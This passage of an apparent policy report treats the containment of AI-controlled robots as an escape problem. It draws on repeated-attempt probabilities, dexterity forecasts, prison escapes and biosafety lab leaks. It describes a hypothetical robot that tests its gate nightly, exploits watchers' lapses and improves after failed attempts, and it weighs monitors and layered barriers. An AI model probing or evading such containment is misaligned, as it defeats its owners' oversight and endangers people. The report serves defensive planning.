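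### One success may be enough

The first demonstration of a skill can matter a great deal for containment, even though engineers rightly treat it as a long way from a product. A customer wants a robot that folds towels correctly nearly every time, but a robot might escape its cell by opening the latch once.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

*chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

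A robot that succeeds on 5% of its attempts, close to the best result for direct control in July, has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99% |
| 52% | 52% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

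In practice, a robot's attempts are rarely independent. If its fingers are too thick to get behind a latch, the hundredth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. Berman and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they asked models to plan a robot dog's whole route from a map. On the harder courses, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 completed a single trial, even after twenty practice runs.

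A model can also get better at a task with practice. In simple control tasks, such as keeping a ball in the air with pinball flippers, Berman and colleagues found that newer Claude models mostly started no better than older ones but improved much more on later tries. Some benchmarks now include practice. In one described in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a model practises each task five times with a simulated humanoid, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and then faces ten new scenes. A robot that fails to open a latch could similarly start its next attempt with notes on what went wrong.

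The owner's best protection against repeated attempts is to notice the failures. Suppose a sensor has an independent 90% chance of detecting each attempt, and detection always stops the robot for good before it gets out. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the robot's chance of ever escaping is about 0.6%, even with unlimited attempts. That chance rises to 31% if the sensor detects only one attempt in ten, and with no detection the robot eventually gets out.

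Greater skill raises the risk even in the well-watched cell. The chance of escape is about 5% for a robot that succeeds on half its attempts and 10% for one that never fails, because the sensor misses 10% of attempts. An unwatched cell becomes unsafe much earlier, when robots can open its latch one time in twenty, because a robot left alone overnight might have time for twenty half-hour attempts.

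Owners can further reduce the risk of escape by treating a failed attempt as a warning. Scratches around a bolt head, or a log entry of the gripper closing on a door handle, are reasons to take the robot out of service before it gets better at removing bolts or opening doors.

### What the forecasts imply

Forecasts of robot manipulation range from this month to several decades away, partly because forecasters have different achievements in mind.

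In early 2026, Rintamaki's *The One Nine Thesis* suggested that by the end of the year robots "could" manipulate objects at human speed, with at least 90% general-purpose reliability in the real world. Rintamaki gave no probability and called the available measurements primitive. With less than four weeks left in the year, this looks very unlikely to happen. Helix 2.5 completed 56% of its trials on chores it had trained for. In Figure's video, it took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

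Playground projects that if robots keep improving as fast as they have since September, the best system should complete 90% of the most difficult tasks on one real-robot benchmark by November 2027, with each task taking minutes and costing about $12. Three months is a short basis for projecting a year ahead, especially since progress was much slower the year before. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six, which would mean 2032 or later. Brooks forecasts that humanoids that can do manual work as well as people are more than decades away.

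| Forecast | What robots would be able to do | When | What it would mean for an owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rintamaki | Handle objects at human speed with 90% reliability | End of 2026 | Barriers rated against human attackers lose the extra margin that slow robots gave them |
| Playground | Finish nine in ten of a benchmark's hardest tasks, in minutes | November 2027, at the current pace | There is time for about one round of improvements |
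| Holson | Work usefully in homes as a product | 2032 or later | Homes have several years before such robots are common |
| Brooks | Match people at manual work | Not for decades | Latches and bolts outlast the present generation of robots |

The last two forecasts are about products that work reliably, but a robot can open a latch long before it can do so reliably. Holson points out that Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but Holson could not buy a ride until 2024. If robot hands follow the same course, there could be years when robots are too unreliable for anyone to buy one to open doors, but one left to try all night could still get a door open. Containment planned around the arrival of dependable household robots would therefore come too late.

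Whether the date is 2027 or 2032 also matters less for a fence than for most purchases, because a fence built now may still be standing in 2036, well after both dates. Only a forecast like Brooks's would justify building it with the bolt heads on the inside, and the results of 2026 have made that forecast harder to rely on. The nearer dates matter more for a robot already working behind an old fence. Its owner could wait a year to see whether the autumn's pace continues, as long as somebody watches the cell in the meantime.

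## What prison escapes show

Forecasters usually compare robot hands with human hands, and prisons have long held people with full use of theirs. A prisoner has the dexterity to use almost any tool, and can study a lock for months and try again after a failed escape. If prisons hold such people reliably, dexterity alone does not make containment hopeless.

### How often prisoners get out

In England and Wales, almost nobody breaks out of a closed prison. The prison service, HMPPS (2026), recorded 14 escapes in the year to March 2026, and all 14 prisoners escaped from escorts while travelling or at a place such as a court or hospital. The Ministry of Justice's *Offender Management Statistics Bulletin, England and Wales* (2026) gives a prison population of 87,342 at the end of that period.

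HMPPS classes walking out of an open prison as absconding rather than escape, because the prisoner does not overcome a physical barrier or restraint. HMPPS also counts prisoners who fail to return from temporary release and those it releases by mistake.

| How prisoners got out | Number in the year to March 2026 | Per 100,000 prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking out of a closed prison | 0 | 0 |
| Escaping from an escort | 14 | 16 |
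| Failing to return from temporary release | 51 | 58 |
| Absconding from an open prison | 78 | 89 |
| Release by mistake | 192 | 220 |

The rates in the last column use all prisoners as the denominator, although only those in open prisons can abscond. There were 112 absconds per 1,000 people held in open prisons for theft.

HMPPS released nearly 14 times as many prisoners by mistake as escaped, for reasons such as a misplaced warrant or a miscalculated sentence. The equivalent for a robot might be a technician who forgets to lock the gate after a repair, and a stronger lock would not prevent either kind of mistake.

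The longer record is also good, which matters because a single year without a breakout could be luck. Alex Chalk (2024), then Justice Secretary, told Parliament that there were 16 escapes from prisons between April 2010 and March 2023, compared with 146 in the 13 years before. That is about 1.2 a year, or 1.4 per 100,000 prisoners at the current population. The yearly totals in the Ministry of Justice's *Public protection* (2025), which include escapes from escorts, add up to 158 over the same 13 years, so about nine in ten escapes happened outside the walls. Even these are rare, at one escape per 54,000 journeys with the contractors who do most of the escorting.

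American figures are much harder to turn into a rate. State and federal prisons had 1,254,200 prisoners at the end of 2023, according to *Prisoners in 2023* (Mueller and Kluckow, 2025). The United States Sentencing Commission's *Escape Offenses* lists 303 federal cases involving escape in the 2023 fiscal year, but it counts sentences rather than breakouts. It leaves out everyone sentenced by a state court and can include people who walked away from a halfway house. State records are also hard to use. Colorado, for example, leaves both escapees and prisoners absent without leave out of its counts of admissions and releases, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. The most useful American evidence comes from inquiries into particular escapes.

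### Britain's reforms since 1966

After the spy George Blake escaped in 1966, the British government asked Earl Mountbatten to investigate. Mountbatten proposed four security categories, which the prison service still uses. Category A is for people whose escape would be highly dangerous, and Category D is for those the service can trust in an open prison. The service can therefore spend the most on the few prisoners who need the tightest security. The owner of many robots could similarly reserve the strongest cells for the ones with hands and tools.

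Mountbatten also wanted to put the most dangerous prisoners in a single fortress. Michael Howard (1995), then Home Secretary, recounted that the government accepted the idea but did not carry it out, because a second report, in 1968, advised against it. The prison service instead spread these prisoners among a small number of high-security prisons.

In September 1994 six Category A prisoners with two guns escaped from the special secure unit at one of these prisons, Whitemoor. Prison staff and police caught all six within about half a mile. Sir John Woodcock, a former chief inspector of police, led the inquiry, and Howard (1994) presented its findings to Parliament. Prisoners had so many belongings that officers could not search the cells properly, yet official returns recorded full searches. In the same debate Jack Straw, speaking for the opposition, said that the prisoners had made their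 escape equipment in the unit's hobbies room.

Woodcock's main advice to the prison service was "to comply with its own written instructions". Woodcock also wrote that staff ignored so many procedures so regularly that the escape could have happened on any day of the week (Mills, 1994, *IRA escape a `disaster waiting to happen'*).

Fifteen days after Howard presented these findings, three prisoners escaped from Parkhurst, on the Isle of Wight. This time control of keys and workshop tools had failed, along with supervision. Howard (1995) admitted that the chief inspector of prisons had written to warn him three months earlier about weaknesses in searching and in the supervision of visits at Parkhurst. Howard had asked for a report, and the head of the prison service had replied, on the governor's advice, that the prison had carried out all the inspector's recommendations. At both prisons,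 senior managers had paperwork that described much better security than the prison actually had.

Parkhurst was also still installing geophones, sensors that detect vibrations in the ground. Straw told Parliament that, according to the official inquiry, the escape could not have happened if the geophones had been working. General Sir John Learmont, who led the inquiry, made 127 recommendations and revived Mountbatten's idea of a single fortress. Straw (1999), by then Home Secretary, rejected the fortress but accepted 118 of the recommendations at least in part. He credited the two inquiries with greatly improving physical security and changing how staff thought about security in their daily work.

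Escapes fell sharply in the years after the inquiries, as the Ministry of Justice's figures show:

| Year to March | Escapes from prisons and escorts | Absconds from open prisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 131 | 1,115 |
| 2004 | 49 | 1,301 |
| 2015 | 13 | 181 |
| 2025 | 12 | 57 |

Open prisons provide a rough comparison group, because nobody was strengthening their walls. Between 1997 and 2004 escapes fell by 63% while absconds from open prisons rose by 17%. Prisoners had evidently not become less eager to leave, so escapes most likely fell because closed prisons and escorts had become more secure. The later figures are harder to interpret. Absconds fell by 96% between 2004 and 2025 with no barriers to stop them, so something else was keeping people in. Better choices about whom to send to open prisons could be part of the explanation. Whatever reduced absconds may also have reduced escapes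 from closed prisons.

Counting escapes also gives each one equal weight. A letter published in The Independent in October 1995 defended the prison service against Learmont's criticism but conceded that the falling number of escapes did not reflect the significance of those from Whitemoor and Parkhurst. The later record is still good when seriousness is taken into account, since only two Category A prisoners have escaped in the past 29 years.

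Lapses continued after the reforms. In September 2023 Daniel Khalife, who was awaiting trial on spying charges, escaped from Wandsworth prison in London while working in the kitchen. David Lammy (2026), as Justice Secretary, reported that investigators had found failings in how staff searched prisoners, cells and vehicles and in how they counted prisoners. Under the prison's own policy, Khalife should not have had the kitchen job, and staff missed a chance to remove him from it. The investigators found no evidence of corruption. The Great Yarmouth Mercury reports that a security audit after the escape identified "81 points of failure" and led to upgrades of cameras that had not worked for more than a year.

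### Clinton and New Orleans

In June 2015 two murderers escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York. The state's Inspector General blamed complacent and complicit staff. According to the Associated Press' *Investigation finds major security lapses in prison breakout*, officers had failed to search employees' bags, searched cells inadequately and counted prisoners negligently at night. A civilian tailor shop employee smuggled in tools. WTSP reports that the Inspector General also criticised a guard's reckless actions.

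One of the two men, David Sweat, spent 85 nights out of his cell preparing the escape, according to the Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break* (2016). The building had delayed him for months, even with smuggled tools, but delay is useful only if somebody notices the attempt. The night counts did not need to be very good to catch him. If they had an independent 5% chance each night of revealing that he was missing, his chance of getting through all 85 nights would have been 0.95⁸⁵, or about 1%.

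State legislator O'Donnell said the manhunt lasted three weeks and cost $23 million (*O'Donnell Statement Regarding the Inspector General Report on Clinton Escape*). The prison service then added cameras, metal detectors, thermal detection and more thorough cell inspections. Two years after the escape, however, another employee in the same tailor shop was having a relationship with a prisoner and smuggling in food and cash. This time an officer noticed her behaving strangely, and police arrested her. Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018) adds that inspectors found officers asleep on duty and basement doors unlocked.

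The escape from the Orleans Justice Center, a New Orleans jail, involved more physical failures. Brook reports in *New Orleans sheriff indicted after investigation into jailbreak, escape of 10 inmates* that ten men got out on 16 May 2025 and that the jail took more than seven hours to notice. The sheriff, Susan Hutson, blamed faulty door locks and said she had been asking for money to improve the building. The jail had opened only in 2015. Over the previous two years, monitors appointed by a federal court had warned of understaffing, lax supervision and a steep rise in "internal escapes".

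An employee may have been involved here too. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill announces arrest of jail employee* alleges that a maintenance worker admitted following an escapee's instructions instead of reporting them. About a year after the escape, a grand jury indicted Hutson on 30 counts, including malfeasance and falsifying public records. The Attorney General's *Orleans Parish Sheriff, Chief Financial Officer Indicted* alleges that her failure to take "even minimal precautions" enabled the escape, but prosecutors do not accuse her of helping the prisoners. Neither the arrest nor the indictment is a finding of guilt.

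Six months after the escape, the attorney general told Axios that she knew of only one of the jail's 24 housing units where workers had replaced the locks and hinges (*Unclear what's changed since New Orleans' historic jailbreak*, 2025).

### Walls or watching

Investigators or officials identified weaknesses in several layers of security after each escape:

| Escape | What failed |
|---|---|
| Whitemoor, 1994 | Searches, control of tools, supervision |
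| Parkhurst, 1995 | Control of keys and tools, supervision, missing sensors |
| Clinton, 2015 | Searches, night counts, employees who helped |
| Wandsworth, 2023 | Searches, counts, choice of job, camera maintenance |
| New Orleans, 2025 | Locks, staffing, supervision, allegedly an employee |

In all five cases, staff failed to watch prisoners properly, while locks or walls were a main complaint only in New Orleans. This does not necessarily mean that high security depends on searching and watching and that walls matter little.

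Inquiries examine only the prisons from which somebody escaped, so the contribution of a wall that defeats every attempt is easy to overlook. Lapses are also common in prisons from which nobody escapes. Ministry of Justice figures published in 2025 show that internal auditors rated 24 of 118 prisons as a concern, or a serious concern, for how well they followed security procedures. Yet no more than four prisoners have broken out of the whole system in any year since 2005. If investigators examined the routines of a prison with no escapes, they would probably find some of the same lapses that inquiries find after an escape.

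The best evidence that walls prevent escapes comes from comparing open and closed prisons. Open prisons hold the people the prison service trusts most, and 78 of them absconded in the latest year. Closed prisons hold everyone else, including those with the strongest reasons to leave, and none of them broke out. Closed prisons also have more staff and stricter routines, so walls can't explain the whole difference, but they probably explain a large part of it.

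Prisons clearly don't keep all tools away from prisoners. HMPPS reported 13,284 finds of weapons in the latest year, or about 36 a day, and 11,916 finds of mobile phones. Prisoners had presumably had some of these objects for a while before anyone found them. Nobody broke out, which suggests that a prison can hold its prisoners despite a good deal of smuggling as long as the other layers work. Clinton was different because the tools were suited to getting through the barrier and nobody was checking whether Sweat was in bed.

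Walls and watching are hard to rank because each depends on the other. A wall gives staff time to notice an escape attempt, and a count is useful only if the prisoner is still inside the prison. But for a prison that already has good walls, the five escapes suggest that extra money is better spent on checking that staff actually do the counts and searches. Similarly, a robot cell with a strong fence and a camera that nobody watches would probably benefit more from having someone watch the camera than from a stronger fence.

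### What watching costs

High-security prisons cost considerably more per place than ordinary ones, largely because they employ more staff per prisoner. Constant watching would be expensive for robot owners too. Watching one robot cell around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, which would cost $219,000 at an illustrative $25 an hour. Having one person watch twenty cells would cut this to about $11,000 per cell, but that person would be more likely to miss something.

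A stronger door is mostly a one-time expense, whereas watching prisoners costs money every day. Staff also tend to become less watchful when nothing happens, as the sleeping officers in New York showed. Where escapes are rare, staff get very little practice in dealing with them and few reminders of why the counts matter.

Owners of robots can avoid some of this by automating the checks. A scale under a robot's parking place could confirm every second that the robot is there, whereas prisons cannot check on prisoners that often at night. This would avoid the lapses of bored guards, but somebody would still have to test the scale and respond to its alarms. Equipment that nobody maintains can break, as the cameras at Wandsworth did.

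### Where robots are easier to hold than prisoners

Sweat needed 85 nights to prepare his escape, but a robot can't work at night if its owner removes its battery every evening. The owner can also search the robot thoroughly, because it has no piles of belongings like those that hindered searches at Whitemoor.

Prisons have to let prisoners out for trials and medical treatment, and most escapes happen on such trips. A robot may need to travel for repairs, but it can do so in a crate with its battery removed. Prisons also have to balance security against decent treatment many times a day, for example when they allow family visits. Howard reported Woodcock's view that only closed visits, which keep prisoner and visitor physically apart, would be completely secure, though Woodcock recognised that there were other things to consider. A robot doesn't need family visits, so the owner of a robot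 cell can ban visitors.

Most people in open prisons stay although no wall stops them, partly because they expect to be free soon and would risk a longer sentence by leaving. A robot might not have these motives for staying.

### Where robots are harder to hold

Prisoners' equipment has improved since Mountbatten's time, and Learmont thought in 1995 that better explosives and weapons had made the threat to high-security prisons much greater. But prisoners' hands have not become more capable, and British prisons still needed seven years to cut escapes by 63%. A seven-year programme of improvements would be much too slow for robots if their precision kept improving at this autumn's pace.

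Prisoners can't copy their skills to one another as robots of the same model can, so a prison service can take years after an escape to hold an inquiry and strengthen its other prisons. If a robot gets out of its cell, the owners of similar robots may have to act the same day, for example by switching them all off until somebody understands what happened.

Employees can weaken the containment of both prisoners and robots. The tailor-shop employee at Clinton knew she was breaking the law, and guards can at least search bags for tools that do not belong in a prison. But a warehouse worker who hands a robot a wrench may think they are helping with the job, and bringing a wrench into a warehouse is not suspicious.

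Even a low escape rate would produce many escapes if there were enough robots. If household robots got loose as rarely as people broke out of British prisons between 2010 and 2023, a country with ten million robots would have about 140 escapes a year. Prisons achieved that rate with walls, guards and regular counts, which homes do not have.

Work may be the most important difference between prisoners and robots. The prisoners at Whitemoor used a hobbies room, those at Parkhurst used a workshop, and those at Clinton used a contact in the tailor shop. Khalife had a job in the kitchen at Wandsworth. Prisons provide work and hobbies for reasons such as keeping order and preparing people for release, but in an emergency they can lock everyone in their cells and still do their main job. A robot's owner bought it to work, often with tools and near doors where goods come and go, and earns nothing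 from it while it is locked away. The owner therefore has to give the robot daily opportunities that a careful prison would limit.

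## What escapes from biosafety laboratories show

A laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens can't keep them locked up all the time, because its staff have to take them out and work with them. The owner of a robot is in a similar position. Laboratories also have an established way to decide, before work starts, how much containment a hazard needs, and robot owners could copy it.

### Levels and layers

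Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, usually shortened to BSL-1 to BSL-4.

| Level | Typical hazard | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes not known to cause disease in healthy adults | Ordinary good practice, an open bench and a sink |
| BSL-2 | Microbes that cause disease mainly through cuts, swallowing or splashes | Restricted access, gloves and coats, and cabinets for work that might splash |
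| BSL-3 | Microbes that can cause serious disease when people breathe them in | Cabinets for all open work, double doors, and air that flows inward |
| BSL-4 | Microbes that are often deadly and usually have no treatment | Sealed cabinets, or full suits with their own air supply, in an isolated zone |

The inner layer of containment surrounds the work and consists of safety cabinets, which are enclosed or partly enclosed benches with filtered air, and the clothing or suits that staff wear. The outer layer surrounds the room. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) describes what the World Health Organization (WHO) expects of a BSL-3 laboratory: a separate area, an airlock at the entrance, filters on the air and a lower air pressure than outside. The lower pressure makes air flow in through any small gap instead of out. Laboratories also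 have to treat their waste, including wastewater, before it leaves.

In a robot cell, the inner layer might be a limiter on the arm or a wrench chained to the workbench, and the outer layer would be the fence.

Both layers depend on training and inspection. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with the pathogens and toxins that pose the most severe threats. It had 230 registered organisations at the end of 2024 and carried out 196 inspections that year. The FBI checks the records of everyone who applies for access, and 8,902 people had approval.

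### Matching containment to the hazard

Pathogens fall into four risk groups. Group 1 does not cause disease in healthy adults, while Group 4 is likely to cause serious or lethal disease, usually has no vaccine or treatment, and endangers the community as well as the worker. Garbuglia and colleagues stress that the risk group alone does not determine the biosafety level, because the laboratory also has to consider what its staff will do with the pathogen. Lab Manager, a trade publication, calls the phrase "a Level 3 organism" a category error and usually a sign that someone skipped the risk assessment.

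The core principle of the standard American manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is that each protocol should be assessed individually, because no single document could list every combination of risks and precautions. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual* likewise balances safety measures against the risk in each case.

A similar rule for robots could base containment on the robot's skill and its job, just as biosafety rules base it on the risk group and the laboratory procedure. A robot that can use a wrench would need less containment packing boxes with no tools nearby than working in a repair shop.

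Such a rule would need a measure of skill. ISO 10218 defines Class I robots by mass, force and speed, none of which changes when a robot learns to use a wrench. A testing laboratory could instead rate robots much as *LPS 1175* rates doors, by recording which standard latches and panels a robot can open, with which tools and how quickly. The rating would have to cover the hardware and the model together.

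A pathogen can stay in the same risk group for years, but a robot's rating would need a review after every software update. American organisations registered with the Federal Select Agent Program already have to apply for an amendment when they want to add a pathogen or change their laboratory work. The program approved 960 amendments in 2024, about four per organisation. A regulator of household robots could realistically review each update only once per model, so it would not check the latches and tools around any particular robot.

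Matching containment to a hazard fails when people misidentify the hazard. In Singapore in 2003, a laboratory's sample of West Nile virus also contained the SARS virus. In 2014, a CDC laboratory contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with a highly dangerous one and sent it to another laboratory, which discovered the mistake only after receiving it. In both cases, the staff had chosen precautions for the virus they thought they had. A robot with a new, untested skill would pose the same problem, so it would be prudent to treat every updated robot as more capable than its rating until testing is complete.

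### The record of infections and escapes

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) is the main international count. They searched journals, databases and news reports and found 309 people who caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died. They also found 16 accidental escapes. In four, the pathogen got out of its cabinet or container but stayed within the laboratory, and in the other 12 it got past the outer layer of containment.

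American figures give a better idea of how often the inner layer fails. The Federal Select Agent Program counts a release whenever a pathogen or toxin gets past the inner layer or a worker is exposed to it. It received 273 reports of releases in 2024, none of which caused illness or spread to the community. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives an earlier count of 639 releases reported by American laboratories between 2004 and 2010. Eleven of them involved infections, and no infected worker passed the disease on. The inner layer therefore fails fairly often in American laboratories, but these failures very rarely affect anyone outside.

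Unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that test patients' samples, reported 190 of the 273 releases and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards. Staff there may handle a sample on an open bench and find out only later which pathogen it contained. Most of the people exposed worked outside the regulated system, in laboratories that had not prepared for that pathogen.

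Higher containment seems to limit the damage from laboratory incidents. Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, analysed 1,126 incidents, of which 148 led to outbreaks of at least five cases. Higher containment was protective in their statistical models. This is evidence that an incident in a high-containment laboratory is less likely to turn out badly. Because they studied only incidents, it is not evidence that such laboratories have fewer of them.

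All these counts are incomplete. Blacksell and colleagues relied on public, mostly voluntary reports and warn that their data may be "the tip of the iceberg". Of the 309 infections they counted, 238 were in the United States, partly because of one large outbreak and probably also because American laboratories report more. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, more than double the earlier total, and three extra years can hardly explain the difference. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that no list of such events is complete, in part because the underlying case studies rely on self-reporting.

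Nobody knows exactly how many laboratories there are, either. Garbuglia and colleagues cite counts of 43, 69 and 110 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide, and the count of 69 includes some still under construction. Without reliable counts of escapes and laboratories, researchers can't calculate a dependable escape rate. Regulators could avoid this problem with robots by requiring owners to report escapes, and by recording how many robots are in use, before fleets become large.

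### How pathogens got out

The cases below involve different kinds of failure. The classification is this report's own, and the details come from Blacksell and colleagues and from Garbuglia and colleagues.

| Place and year | What happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2003 | One person caught SARS in a laboratory with poor training and records, air-filter problems and malfunctioning equipment | Procedure and equipment |
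| Beijing, 2004 | A SARS escape from a virology institute exposed 747 people and infected 11 | Procedure |
| Pirbright, England, 2007 | Foot-and-mouth virus leaked from old, damaged drainpipes and reached nearby farms | Maintenance |
| Bethesda, United States, 2014 | Staff moving a laboratory found forgotten smallpox vials in cold storage | Procedure |
| Lanzhou, China, 2019 | A vaccine plant used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people became infected with *Brucella* bacteria | Procedure |

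Blacksell and colleagues attribute 10 of their 16 escapes to procedural errors and only one, Pirbright, to engineering. They don't state the causes of the other five. The disinfection step at the Lanzhou plant was ineffective because the disinfectant was out of date. A robot's emergency stop could likewise look normal for years and then fail when somebody needed it. The vials in Bethesda dated from 1946 to 1964, so several generations of staff had overlooked them. An owner with many robots could also forget one in a storeroom, especially after a change of staff.

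Procedural failures also cause most smaller incidents. Judicial Watch, an American advocacy group, describes a federal report that gives causes for 193 releases. In 138 of them, someone had handled a pathogen or toxin outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment. Protective clothing failed in 22 cases and equipment in nine. Some of the 138 probably involved samples that nobody had identified yet. The nearest equivalent for a robot is a technician running it with the gate open to finish the job faster.

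Garbuglia and colleagues recommend more training, particularly for students, but training has limits. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine infections, mostly among highly educated people with years of experience. Training may still help, since experienced staff may do more of the dangerous work, but an owner can't rely on skilled technicians alone.

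Deliberate acts are rarer in the published record, but one apparently stopped work in 2025 at the Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, Maryland, one of the few places that can do BSL-4 research. According to The Blaze, a health department official told Fox News that a contract researcher had poked holes in a colleague's protective equipment after a lovers' quarrel. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, said he did not hear of the incident for weeks.

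On 29 April the health department halted work at the facility for what it called a "safety stand-down", according to Representative Elfreth's office. A letter published by Senator Chris Van Hollen's office (2026) dates the incident to 10 March, 50 days before the halt. In the letter, written a year later, three members of Congress asked what an FBI investigation had found and when the halt had ended. They thought the halt had closed the laboratory for months.

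If the official account is right, the danger came from a colleague with authorized access. The FBI's checks cover things like criminal convictions and unlawful drug use, and would not reveal a quarrel between two approved researchers. A technician with a grudge could also disable a robot's limiter, even if the limiter were well protected against the robot itself. Requiring two people for any work on a limiter would make such sabotage harder but take more staff time.

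### Small chances at many sites

Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory has a 0.2% chance of an escape each year. A single laboratory would then average one escape in 500 years, and its staff could reasonably think of it as safe. Fifty such laboratories running for ten years add up to 500 site-years. If escapes are independent, then

*chance of at least one escape = 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

The true rate may be well below 0.2%. Blacksell and colleagues found 12 escapes past the outer layer in almost 22 years, and Garbuglia and colleagues cite a count of 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories. Together, these figures give about one reported escape per 6,400 laboratory-years, which would mean a 7.5% chance of an escape from the fifty laboratories in ten years. This estimate is very rough, because many escapes go unreported, there used to be fewer laboratories, and some of the 12 escapes may not have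 been from BSL-3 laboratories. Even at this low rate, an escape is reported somewhere in the world about every two years.

The same arithmetic gives worse results for robots because there could be so many of them. The next table is also illustrative and uses a one-in-a-million chance of escape per robot per year.

| Robots in use | Average escapes per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
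| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99% |

A one-in-a-million chance of escape is already a demanding standard. People broke out of British prisons at about 14 times that rate between 2010 and 2023. For a million robots to have only a 1% chance of any escape in a year, each robot's chance would have to be about one in 100 million. No owner could confirm this by watching their own robots, since even a thousand robots observed for ten years would provide only 10,000 robot-years of evidence.

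### Faults that sites share

These calculations assume that an escape at one site does not make an escape at another more likely. This assumption does not hold for robots that run the same software and sit behind the same type of latch.

Two hypothetical fleets each have a million robots and average one escaped robot a year. In the first, robots escape independently, for unrelated reasons such as a worn hinge or a forgotten lock. In the second, robots escape only through a faulty update, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in any year and lets out 1,000 robots at once. The first fleet has a 63% chance of at least one escape in a given year, and the second only 0.1%. But the first fleet's owners will usually have to deal with only one or two escaped robots at a time, while the second's might have to find 1,000 at once.

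A clean safety record is also much weaker evidence of safety in the second fleet. If the first fleet's robots averaged one escape a year, twenty years without one would be almost impossible, so a clean record would show that they were safer than that. The second fleet has a 98% chance of twenty clean years even though the danger is always present.

Laboratories have had shared failures too. The largest outbreak in Blacksell and colleagues' data infected 109 people with *Salmonella* in teaching and clinical laboratories across 38 American states. It accounted for more than a third of all the infections they found. The laboratories had separate buildings and staff but worked with the same type of bacterium, and Blacksell and colleagues attributed nearly all infections with that type to procedural errors. Children who lived with laboratory workers or students also fell ill.

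Shared faults can also defeat several layers of containment at a single site. If three layers each fail 1% of the time, independently of one another, all three fail together one time in a million. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that a single cause, such as a technician with access to all three, disables them together. The overall chance of failure rises to about one in a thousand, and adding a fourth layer that the same technician can disable would barely reduce it. The money for a fourth layer would be better spent on giving different people control of the existing three.

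### Pathogens multiply and robots may plan

No pathogen in the table got through a barrier that was in good order. Each got out by a route that people had left open. Pathogens don't look for weak points or improve after a failed attempt, so the laboratory record is mainly evidence about human lapses and a poor guide to how a barrier would perform against something trying to get past it.

Occasional lapses in containment could matter much more if a robot is trying to escape. Suppose a technician forgets to lock a robot's gate on one night in 200, at random. A robot that wandered into the gate on one night a year would have a 0.5% chance of finding it unlocked that year. A robot that tested the gate every night would have an 84% chance, unless somebody noticed what it was doing. A lapse rate that is tolerable in a biosafety laboratory might therefore be much too high for containing a robot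 with a reason to leave.

A virus can also escape in ways a robot can't, such as through a cracked pipe or in the body of an infected worker who feels well and goes home.

The comparison favours robots much more clearly after an escape, because an escaped robot does not multiply as a pathogen can. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. *Genomic population structure associated with repeated escape of Salmonella enterica ATCC14028s* traces a laboratory strain, supplied by several companies, that has escaped more than once. Its close relatives now live in rivers and on fruit, vegetables and nuts, and continue to infect people and animals. The paper also lists the H1N1 influenza of 1977 among the escapes that led to epidemics or pandemics. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum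 and colleagues, 2026) counts 70 reported leaks that caused outbreaks among the public.

A missing robot is also much easier to trace than an escaped virus. In late November 2025, African swine fever appeared in wild boar near Barcelona. Spain's Ministry of Agriculture's *ASF confirmatory diagnosis* (2025) listed a laboratory leak among the possible origins and noted that a BSL-3 laboratory stood near the first two outbreaks. Researchers at IRB Barcelona compared the virus's genome with the variants the laboratory studied and found no match.

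IRTA, which runs the laboratory, says the ministry's report of 9 February 2026 confirmed that the virus had not come from there. Diari Catalunya's *State report on swine fever strengthens contaminated food hypothesis* adds that the ministry also ruled out sabotage. Officially clearing the laboratory took more than two months. The owner of a robot cell could count the robots and know within minutes whether one had escaped, but an escaped robot would be harder to spot in a city where many of the same model were out doing authorized work.

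Being able to recover an escaped robot easily helps only if it can be caught before it does harm. In Beijing, health officials could at least look for the people who had been exposed before more of them fell ill. A robot that opens a gas tap can do its damage within minutes of leaving its cell, and catching it an hour later would not undo that. Recovery is therefore a good safeguard when a robot wanders off, but a weak one when somebody has sent it to do harm.

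The closest robots come to multiplying is a shared fault, like the faulty update in the second fleet. If such a fault let 1,000 robots out in one city, and ten teams working nonstop each took an hour to recover a robot, recovering them all would take 100 hours. Nearly all robots with two-hour batteries would have stopped long before then if they couldn't reach a charger.

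## Whether owners will keep robots contained

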